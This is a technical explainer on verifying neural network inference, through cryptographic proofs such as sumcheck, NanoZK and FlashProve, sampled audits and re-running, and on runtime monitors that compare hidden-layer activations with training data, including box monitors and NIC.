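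A commitment doesn't show that the activations are correct, because the provider can commit to (2, 4) as easily as to (1, 5). *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to a model's activations and opens them at selected layers. For LLaMA 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and checking took 0.12% of that time. The paper acknowledges that the openings alone do not establish where the activations came from, and its guarantee about the output is statistical. For a stronger guarantee, the provider has to prove that the arithmetic between one commitment and the next was done correctly.

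### Sumcheck and lookup tables

Sumcheck lets the provider prove a claim about a long sum without making the checker add it up. It needs a commitment that lets the provider prove the value of a weighted sum of the committed data, which a Merkle tree of single numbers does not.

Freivalds' test has already reduced the small network's first layer to one claim, that (7, 2)·(2, 1) = 16. Draw a straight line through the two column sums, with the value 7 at y = 0 and 2 at y = 1. This is 7 − 5y. The corresponding line for the input is 2 − y. Their product is

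g(y) = (7 − 5y)(2 − y) = 5y² − 17y + 14

and the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 16. The proof then has four steps:

1. The provider sends g.
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 14 + 2 = 16.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 8.
4. The provider proves from its commitments that the two lines have the values −8 and −1 at y = 3, and the checker confirms that their product is 8.

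Suppose the provider claims a total of 14 instead. It can send 5y² − 19y + 14, which passes the second step because 14 + 0 = 14. But at y = 3, this gives 2, not 8. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random choice among billions of numbers almost always exposes the false total.

A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 such rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. The checker then has two claims left to verify, one about the weights and one about the layer's input. It checks the first against the weight commitment. The second is a claim about the previous layer's output, which another sumcheck can reduce, so the proof can start at the answer and work back to the prompt. In practice, the provider computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method known as Fiat–Shamir, so it needs no replies from the checker.

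Nonlinear steps such as ReLU, softmax and normalisation are awkward to express as sums of products. For these, both sides agree on a table of permitted pairs of inputs and outputs, such as (−1, 0) and (5, 5) for ReLU, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. A common way to do this is to encode each pair as a single number and compare two sums of fractions. If the encoded entries are 5, 5 and 8, then

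1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 8) = 2/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 8)

The left side has one fraction per use, and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by the number of times the layer used that entry. If the layer uses a pair outside the table, its fraction has no counterpart on the right, so the two sides differ for almost every random X.

### One proof per transformer block

A single proof of a whole language model takes an enormous amount of memory. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, divides the proof into one per transformer block, plus one for the step that turns tokens into vectors and one for the final scores. The provider first runs the model and commits to the activations at every boundary between blocks. Each block's proof then shows that running the block with its committed weights on the committed input activations produces the committed output activations.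 The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal neither the weights nor the activations.

The shared commitments turn the separate proofs into a proof of the whole run. Without them, the small network's provider could prove that the first layer turns (2, 1) into (1, 5), prove that the second turns (2, 4) into (6, 2), and present (6, 2) as the answer. Both proofs would be correct, but the second layer would have started from numbers the first did not produce. In NanoZK, both proofs refer to the same commitment, so the provider would have to open it as both (1, 5) and (2, 4). Wang calculates that a false run of a 32-block model would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, under standard cryptographic assumptions and if the equations in each proof describe the block faithfully.

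The nonlinear steps use tables with 65,536 entries each, which changed the perplexity of three small models by less than one part in 10,000. Speed is a bigger problem. On one processor with 64 GB of memory, proving a full block took 6 seconds at width 16 (the number of activations per token), 40 seconds at width 64 and 94 seconds at width 128. At width 256, the proof of the full block ran out of memory, and proving the attention part alone took 184 seconds.

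The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768, and current models are several times wider. Wang projects 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's width, assuming a GPU would make the slowest cryptographic step 15 to 30 times faster. At that rate, GPT-2's 12 blocks would take about 14 minutes, or about two minutes on 12 GPUs.

Surprisingly, proving the feed-forward part took 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, which Wang attributes to a fixed circuit size of 131,072 rows. In GPT-2, this part has 4.7 million weights, about twice as many as attention, whose circuit had to grow with the square of the width. Each row would have to cover about 36 weights unless the circuit used a shortcut. Someone should reproduce this result before building on it.

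Checking the proof is also slow. It took 41 seconds for 12 layers at widths up to 256, and Wang projects about six minutes at GPT-2's width, or 30 seconds with 12 threads. An ordinary computer can run GPT-2 in less time than that, so at this size the proof keeps the weights secret but doesn't save the customer work.

### What current proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs take so much longer than the computation they cover. AI chips are built to multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use integers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which can take up far more memory than the weights.

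Their November 2026 survey collects the overheads that developers have reported. The table shows five of the survey's systems for proving inference, including the one from Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The last row uses the speed reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

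| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | about 0.68 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU servers | 0.34–0.47 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | one H100 GPU | 0.009 s |

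Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. Input length alone can change the time per token several times over. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2, or 6.5 seconds per token, which is 10 to 20 times the table's figures for that model. In the same tests, increasing the input from 4 to 32 tokens raised the total proving time only 1.8 times. Much of the work concerns the weights and doesn't grow with the input, so the time per token falls as the input gets longer.

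*Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75, and FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only active parameters. Faster GPUs explain part of the improvement over zkLLM. Sable also does not hide the weights. Attestable's figure comes from a company blog post without peer review, and Infobae notes that the company has not released its code.

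FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server running the same model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider spends 39 minutes preparing the weights for about 16 million requests. At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request should take about nine seconds to prove, but Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds from FlashProve's report. The 110 tokens per second figure probably comes from proving many requests together.

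Proving takes so much computation that a provider could prove a few replies chosen by an auditor, but not its whole traffic. Proving is getting faster, though, which supports the expectation that it will become practical. According to Anthropic's report, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

### Integer copies and floating-point runs

Most of these systems prove a slightly different computation from the one providers run. Commercial models compute in floating point and usually pick tokens with some randomness. FlashProve instead proves that an integer version of the model was run, with 4-bit weights and always picking the most probable token. It also accepts at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and reveals the model's architecture.

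Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices. None matched on every token. Nobody had cheated, but small disagreements accumulate over a long reply. If two versions of a model have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, they will agree on an entire 500-token reply less than 1% of the time. A provider that wants to use such proofs must serve the integer version or persuade its customers to accept a looser rule, which permits more tampering.

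Conversion to integers can also damage the model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found that their first integer version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) wrote nonsense. The conversion had limited the residual stream to 12 bits. With about 24 bits, the model worked and chose the same token as the floating-point version at 85% of 334,705 positions in a test text.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the floating-point run itself. The provider's software runs unchanged except for small additions that record activations. After the reply, a background program commits to the recorded numbers and proves a random sample of the computation. For each sampled piece, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and accepts the recorded output if the two match within a rounding tolerance. Because each piece starts from the server's recorded input, rounding differences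 do not build up from layer to layer.

In FlashProve-Next, a single-author preprint without peer review, Song measured the tolerance on five models and found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. However, the tolerance leaves room for cheating. Attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, so a provider can skip them without changing the result by more than rounding would. Song estimates that this could save at most 34 to 55% of the computation on one 4-billion-parameter model for inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The preprint has no connection with Anthropic beyond the name.

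### Proving a random sample of layers

Sampling saves money because the provider does not know in advance which layers it will have to prove. Suppose a share s of the computation is wrong, and the auditor draws k samples, each equally likely to land anywhere in it. All of them miss the wrong part with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the auditor detects the problem with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the computation is wrong, 20 samples detect it 88% of the time. If the provider altered only one of 80 layers, an auditor who checks 20 distinct layers has a 20/80, or 25%, chance of finding it. Sampling works well against a provider that substitutes a smaller model, because every layer changes and one sample is enough to reveal it. A provider that skips one layer in 80 usually escapes detection, but saves only about 1% of the work. Sampling is less suited to catching sabotage, since an attacker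 may need to change only one layer.

Lim and Yong applied sampling to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Their program divided the run into 163 chunks and committed to the activations at every boundary. It then proved five chunks: the first and last, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random from the other 161. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. If one of the 161 chunks were wrong, an audit would have a 3/161 chance (1.9%) of detecting it. If the provider corrupted the same chunk in every request, it would take 37 separate audits to have a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

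An error-correcting code helped Maverick find single errors, but this scheme has no equivalent. It does not spread an error in one chunk to the others, so a stronger proof of the other chunks does not make the error easier to find. The prototype also does not hide the weights.

Lim and Yong require the provider to commit to all boundaries before the sample is drawn, because a provider that already knew the sample could compute those layers honestly and fake the rest. Wang sets the same rule for partial audits with NanoZK. A provider that draws its own sample by hashing its commitments can still cheat by trial and error. It changes a fake activation slightly, commits again, and repeats until the sample misses the fakes. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. At that speed, evading a sample that detects the cheat 88% of the time would take about eight attempts, or a tenth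 of a second, while evading one that detects it 999,999 times in a million would take about three and a half hours.

Lim and Yong propose that an outside party record one set of commitments per request and only then supply a random number. Their software accepts such a number, but the recording service does not exist yet. For proofs without an outside party, Song draws 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in total, so that a provider who keeps retrying is still very unlikely to escape detection. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 samples all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts give the provider less than a one in a trillion chance of success.

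With those settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and always pass. Song defends this tolerance by arguing that realistic cheats affect far more of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for instance, makes nearly all of it wrong. Reducing the tolerated share to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song also acknowledges that the samples would rarely catch a provider that sets the activations for the earlier tokens to zero at one layer, because the later layers are then consistent with each other. This could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation counts as wrong.

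A much faster kind of sampling reveals committed values without proving the arithmetic. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all activations and then reveals those on selected paths through the network, along with the weights that connect them. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while proving the same model with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The customer receives 3.4 MB of data, including some of the provider's weights.

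### Running the model again, or trusting the chip

If the checker has its own copy of the weights, it can run the model again and compare the results. With *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, the provider keeps a fingerprint of the last layer's 128 largest activations for this comparison. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while all of that layer's activations would take up 262 KB. The last layer depends on all the others, so comparing it checks the whole network indirectly. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

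*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) disputes that. It reports that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. It also raises the more fundamental objection that a provider can produce the text by any means, run the right model over it afterwards, and submit perfect activations. The fingerprint shows that the activations match the text, but not that the model generated it.

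Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. The provider and checker use the same random seed, so the checker can work out which token the model should have picked. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match. When one doesn't, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below the expected one, then averages these gaps over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, this distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen altered batch scored worse than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens but has the weakness of all fingerprints. On one model, a slight increase in the randomness of sampling was harder to detect when the provider and checker used different GPUs. The paper is a preprint.

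Re-running takes less GPU time than the original run because the checker already has the full text, so the model can read all the tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. Karvonen and colleagues put the time for a check at a fifth to a third of the original GPU time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, claim about 1%. Their formula divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens, but the checker also has to process the answer, so the higher estimate is more believable. VeriLLM distributes the checking over a network of independent computers, most of which must be honest.

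Trusted hardware requires neither a proof nor a second run. The processor isolates a program from everything else on the machine and uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement identifying the program. Customers can then check that it is the program they expect. Xia and colleagues describe this method as fast, but it shifts the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Wang and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from details such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The signature also does not verify the program's arithmetic, so a defective chip could sign a wrong result, whereas no provider could feasibly produce a proof of one.

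| Method | What the checker must have | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every layer | commitment to the weights | the cryptography and the checking software |
| Sampled proofs | commitment to the weights, unpredictable sample | the same, and that the cheat is not too small |
| TOPLOC | weights, prompt, answer, fingerprint | its own run of the model |
| Token-DiFR | weights, prompt, answer, random seed | its own run of the model |
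| VeriLLM | results from the checking computers | an honest majority of those computers |
| Trusted hardware | the maker's public key, identity of the program | the chip's maker and its isolation |

Re-running is the sensible choice for open models, since anyone can obtain the weights. With a closed model, the customer lacks the weights and often the provider's hidden instructions, so the remaining options are proofs, trusted hardware, or an auditor with confidential access who re-runs the model.

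An outsider also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol does not accept false statements. The team warns, according to Help Net Security, that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the program that runs may not match exactly. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed on every test with a slower one written in Lean.

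### What the committed weights are worth

A proof ties an answer to the weights behind a commitment, but the provider chose those weights. Lim and Yong observe that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A provider could commit to a small model, advertise it as a large one, and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Someone has to connect the commitment to a known model. For example, an evaluator could test the committed model and publish the results with its fingerprint.

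A valid proof is also not evidence that the weights are good. If a network classifies a scooter as a car, the provider can still prove that it ran every layer. Wang likewise excludes altered inputs and poisoned training data from NanoZK's aims.

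## Comparing a layer's activations with those seen in training

If a network trained without scooters classifies one as a car, its output scores may not reveal the mistake. A classifier has to choose one of the classes it learned in training, and it can give that class a high score even when the object belongs to none of them. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three kinds of clothing and then gave it pictures of a fourth. The network tended to give one or two of its three classes scores near zero, as it did for the clothing it was trained on.

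Researchers in runtime monitoring check a network's decision by comparing its hidden-layer activations with those recorded on training inputs that it classified correctly. If a new input produces activations unlike any of those, the network is extrapolating, and its decision deserves less trust. The recorded activations stand in for a specification, because nobody can write down in advance what a hidden layer's activations should be. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, call this missing specification one of the main challenges in designing a monitor. The approach assumes, as Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly, that layers near the output produce similar activations for inputs of the same class and different ones for other inputs.

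### On-off patterns

The monitor that Cheng and colleagues built in 2018 records only which neurons are active in one layer near the output. After training, their program runs the training images through the network again and writes 1 for each active neuron in that layer and 0 for each inactive one. It stores the patterns of correctly classified images in a separate set for each class. When a new image arrives, the monitor looks up its pattern in the set for the class the network predicted and raises an alarm if the pattern is missing.

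A layer with 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so even an ordinary new image often produces one that differs slightly from those in the set. The monitor can therefore accept any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of one in the set. The Hamming distance is the number of positions where two patterns differ. If the set contains 001, a distance of 1 also admits 101, 011 and 000.

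A binary decision diagram stores these sets compactly as a chart of yes-or-no questions, one per neuron, in which patterns with the same ending share a path. A lookup needs at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. To admit patterns that differ in the first neuron, the program removes the question about it, so that 001 becomes "anything, then 01". The diagrams become unmanageable beyond about 200 neurons, so in wider layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the chosen class's score.

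They tested the monitor on the digit and traffic-sign networks described earlier. For the digits, it watched a layer of 40 neurons. If a fault means a wrong answer, their percentages correspond to these rates:

| Hamming distance | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.4% | 32% |

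For the traffic signs, they built a monitor for the stop sign alone and watched 21 of 84 neurons. At distance 0, it raised an alarm on 33% of the images. At distance 3, it did so on 4.6%, and the network had misclassified more than half of those. The smallest set that fits all their percentages has 240 images. On a set of that size, raising the distance from 0 to 3 would have reduced the false alarms from 71 to 5 and the detected errors from 8 to 6. This is a much better trade-off than for the digits, but it is based on only a few errors.

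An alarm from such a monitor always means that the training data produced neither that pattern nor one close to it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. But an alarm does not mean that the network's decision is wrong, and at distance 0, 89% of the alarms were for digits that the network had read correctly.

### Boxes

On-off patterns don't show how strongly a neuron responds. In the small network from the first section, the activations (1, 5) and (4, 1) both have the pattern 11. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor instead records each neuron's lowest and highest activation for each class.

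Suppose the first layer's two activations ranged from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 6 on the training inputs of one class. The input (2, 1) produces (1, 5), which lies within both ranges, so the monitor accepts it. The input (5/3, −7/3) produces (4, 1), which lies outside both, so the monitor rejects it even though the layer computed the activations correctly.

Two ranges form a rectangle, and the ranges of a whole layer form its equivalent in many dimensions, a box. One class may occupy several separate regions, so the program first divides its activations into clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around k centres. It adds clusters until another one brings little improvement, then draws a box around each. At runtime, the monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box for the chosen class. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes by a fixed percentage. (Some later monitors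 add a margin that provably covers small changes to the input.)

To test the monitor on unfamiliar inputs, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs, and a mixture of animals and vehicles) and treated the remaining classes as unknown. They published the detection and false-positive rates only as bar charts. The box monitor clearly outperformed a threshold on the network's confidence when the network had been trained on few classes. On digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by about 9% eliminated the false alarms.

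In another test, the boxes were also built from the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects the data it was built from. Detection often barely changed, which suggests that collecting more training data could reduce false alarms without making the boxes much too large.

Box monitors use little memory and computing time. Each box is stored as two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data. On a laptop, monitoring took 0.2 to 0.7 milliseconds per image, even with several layers monitored. When Henzinger and colleagues ran the on-off monitor on a single layer of 40 neurons, it took 1.7 milliseconds per image. On a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory at 8 GB.

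### Correlated neurons and the size of the accepted region

When neurons vary together, a box accepts combinations of values unlike those seen in training. Suppose the training activations in the example were (0, 2), (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 6). The second neuron tends to rise with the first, but the box records only each neuron's range, 0 to 3 and 2 to 6. It therefore accepts (0, 6) and (3, 2), although no training activation combines a low value of one neuron with a high value of the other.

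The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. If a layer has 40 neurons, grouped into 20 pairs, and the training activations of each pair fill half of that pair's rectangle, then the layer's training activations fill at most 1/2²⁰ of its box, or about one part in a million, but the monitor would accept the rest of the box too.

One remedy is to also limit the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, which turns the box into a shape called an octagon. In the example, the second activation always exceeded the first by 2 to 4. An octagon therefore rejects (0, 6), where the difference is 6, and (3, 2), where it is −1, but still accepts (1, 5). The number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. On the digits, Henzinger and colleagues' octagon monitor took 121 seconds and their box monitor took 2. The box monitor also detected more unknown digits and raised fewer false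 alarms, but it covered four layers and the octagon monitor only one, so the test does not show that boxes are the better shape.

Clustering is another remedy. If the program divides the four training points into two clusters, the first box covers 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and 2 to 4 in the second, and the other box covers 2 to 3 and exactly 6. Both boxes reject (0, 6) and (3, 2), but they also reject (1, 5), which the network may well classify correctly. Enlarging a region can only remove alarms, whether correct or false, and shrinking it can only add them. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, engineers need a shape that fits the data better.

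Wu and colleagues propose a way to measure how much empty space clustering removes. They divide the overall box into a grid of cells and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five points and a grid of 25 cells, the boxes around two clusters touch only seven cells. Engineers can use the share of cells touched to choose the number of clusters.

The monitor has boxes for correctly classified training inputs and also for inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the class. It accepts activations that lie only in a box of the first kind, returns "uncertain" if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. Suppose the misclassified inputs in the example had activations from 2 to 4 for the first value and from 5 to 7 for the second. The monitor would accept (1, 5), return "uncertain" for (3, 6) and reject (4, 1).

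Wu and colleagues built 480 of these monitors for a digit network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings. They tested the monitors on 10,000 pictures of digits and 10,000 of clothing. Building all the monitors took 2,473 seconds and testing them took 85 seconds. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many pictures of clothing, which is a weak result because clothing looks so different from digits that it should be easy to detect. Smaller clusters greatly reduced the misses.

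With small clusters, the "uncertain" verdicts mostly disappeared. This could mean that correct and incorrect decisions produce clearly different activations, but Wu and colleagues warn that the clusters may have shrunk to single points. There was also little data on mistakes, because the network misclassified only 0.24% of its 60,000 training images, or about 14 per digit.

### Distance-based scores

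Other detectors measure how far the activations are from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which applies it to a language model that screens prompts for safety, gives the formula

d_c(x) = √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

where f(x) is the vector of activations, μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. The detector raises an alarm if the distance to the nearest class average exceeds a threshold. For two neurons with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, activations that are 1 above average on both neurons have a distance of about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the distance is 4.5. A box centred on the average would treat the two cases alike. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud and that all the clouds have the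 same shape. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the closest stored training activations, but they have to store and search those activations.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) also turn the box monitor into a score. They count the values that fall outside the nearest box, or add up how far outside they fall, then average the result over the classes, weighted by the network's confidence in each. They compared it with other detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using an older convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). The table shows each detector's AUC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

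| Detector | Very different images, ResNet-50 | Similar images, ResNet-50 | Similar images, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 85.2% | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3% | 55.4% | 79.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2% | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Box score | 95.1% | 78.6% | 82.3% |

The box score is the researchers' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The other rows weaken the case that hidden layers give a better warning than the output. On ResNet-50, the network's confidence was better than either distance for detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training images. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that no method wins on every dataset and network.

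Monitoring more layers does not always help. On a smaller image collection, Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding earlier layers raised the AUC from 83.5% to 90.0% for images very different from the training images but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.1% for similar ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar images share. Wu and colleagues found that the output layer was the best layer to monitor for digits, while the fourth-to-last layer was usually better for clothing. Henzinger and colleagues had more success monitoring several layers, and the extra layers mainly added correct alarms on the digits. They gave each layer its own boxes, so their monitor does not test whether one layer's activations fit the previous layer's.

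### Performance on a recent benchmark

The results for unfamiliar images can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' rates, which count wrong answers. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recommend calling monitoring for unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution monitoring" and monitoring for inputs that the network gets wrong "out-of-model-scope monitoring".

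An independent benchmark from September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, shows that the first task remains hard. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as an image of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods, on eight image classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

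The best combination of detector and network, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B, detected 35.6% of the unfamiliar images. On ResNet-50, the best detector found only 19.8%. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the best combination would raise about 36 correct alarms and 495 false ones. These rates slightly overstate performance because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 detectors after seeing the results.

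Detection rates depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. With another of the eight networks and the best detector for each dataset, the rate was 98.8% for photographs of plants, 83.1% for NINCO (an earlier set that its creators had checked by hand) and 35.0% for the new images. Weak detectors may not be the only reason for the low figure, because ImageNet's training images probably contain similar labelling mistakes. If the network was trained on images of small fish labelled "electric ray", a monitor that accepts another such image is correct that it resembles the training data, but the benchmark counts it as a miss.

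Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images to written descriptions. These networks detected 86% of the unfamiliar objects on average when given the objects' correct names, and 41% when given names that a language model had suggested in advance. Their activations therefore contain enough information to recognise most of the unfamiliar objects, but a monitor cannot fully use it without knowing which objects to expect.

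## Checking whether one layer's output fits the previous layer's

The pattern and box monitors check each layer separately, so they can accept activations in two layers that never occurred together in training. Some researchers argue that in many errors, every layer looks normal on its own, but one layer's output does not fit the previous layer's.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, illustrate the idea with a network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B:

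| Input | Active neurons in one layer | Active neurons in the next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Ordinary B | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Altered A, classified as B | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8 |

An attacker has slightly changed the last input. Its pattern is typical of class A in the first of these layers and of class B in the next. A monitor that compares each layer with the training data as a whole accepts both patterns, because only their combination is new. A monitor with separate patterns for each class could catch the attack only if it checked the earlier layer, where the pattern 1, 2, 3 never occurs for class B.

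This check comes closest of all resemblance checks to validating a transition. It still doesn't check execution, because even the combination in the last row is the correct result for that input. An unusual combination means that the input produced layer outputs that did not occur together in training.

### The analogy with control flow

The idea behind NIC comes from software security. An attacker can hijack an ordinary program by making it jump to instructions it should not reach at that point. Control-flow integrity prevents this by checking that each jump comes from a permitted place. In one of the paper's examples, only two lines of a program may call a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. A test at the top of the function confirms that the call came from one of those lines, and another confirms that the input is not negative.

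ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently, which is something like a branch in a program. The set of active neurons shows which branch each neuron took. NIC therefore checks whether the active neurons in one layer plausibly lead to those in the next, much as control-flow integrity checks where a jump came from. It also checks whether each layer's values are typical, which corresponds to the test for negative numbers.

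The analogy is imperfect because engineers can work out which lines may call a function by reading the program, but nobody has a list of permitted combinations for a network. NIC has to learn from examples which combinations are usual, so a rare but legitimate input can raise an alarm.

### How NIC reduces a layer to a verdict

The obvious way to learn which combinations are normal would be to join the activations of two neighbouring layers into one long vector. But one network in the NIC experiments had a layer with 802,816 neurons, so a joined vector could have 1.6 million entries. Even a large training set would cover such a space too thinly to show which regions are normal. NIC avoids the problem by reducing each layer to a short list of class probabilities:

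1. The engineer cuts the network after a layer, freezes the weights up to that point, and attaches a small classifier with the same classes as the full network. Training adjusts only the classifier, which learns to guess the answer from that layer's features. The engineer repeats this for every layer.
2. The program runs sound training inputs through the network and records the classifiers' probabilities. With ten classes, two neighbouring layers give 20 numbers.
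3. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the program fits a one-class model to these numbers. Such a model learns the region that normal examples occupy and needs no abnormal ones.
4. The program fits another one-class model to each layer's own activations.
5. At runtime, every model estimates how well the new input fits the normal examples, and a final one-class model turns these estimates into a single verdict.

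Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. One layer responds to wings, teeth and fur, and the next to more abstract features such as having two wings or four legs. The first layer's classifier may label a bird as a bat while the next layer's classifier labels it as a bird, so the pair "bat, bird" occurs in training. The pair "dog, bird" almost never occurs, so NIC treats it as suspicious.

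The paper's case study shows the same kind of jump in a network trained to recognize the faces of 2,622 people. An attacker had retrained part of the network so that it identified any photograph with a small patch on it as "A.J. Buckley". For a patched photograph of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, the classifier on layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 0.87, while the one on layer 18 gave Buckley 0.93. In a typical pair of outputs for clean photographs, both classifiers gave Pellegrino about 0.9. NIC detects patched inputs like this one but doesn't distinguish a network with tampered weights from one that is simply easy to fool.

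Compressing activations into class probabilities loses information, so the pair check treats two very different sets of activations as identical if they lead to the same probabilities. Ma and colleagues would have preferred to relate one layer's features directly to the next layer's, but that would have required the huge vectors they were trying to avoid.

### NIC's results

NIC's developers tested it on 13 networks and 11 kinds of attack. Some attacks made calculated changes to pixels, while others added spots of dirt, changed the lighting or used a patch like the one in the case study. Detection was above 90% in almost every test and often reached 100%. The false-positive rate was mostly below 4% on digits, faces and small colour images, but ranged from 7.2% to 15.9% across the ImageNet networks.

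The most useful experiment for the argument about relations switched off one half of NIC at a time. For one ImageNet network, the results were:

| Check | Detection: few pixels changed a lot | Detection: many pixels changed slightly | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between layers | 100% | 30% | 5.8% |
| Each layer's values | 12–29% | 99% | 1.4% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 7.2% |

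The single-layer check missed most of the attacks in the first column of results, while the relation check caught them all. This is good evidence that some errors are much easier to detect between layers than within them. Slight changes to many pixels are easier to detect within layers, because they push the values in the first few layers away from normal, and the features there are still too primitive for the classifiers' outputs to mean much. The combined check's false-positive rate is exactly the sum of the two separate rates, so combining the checks brought in the false alarms of both.

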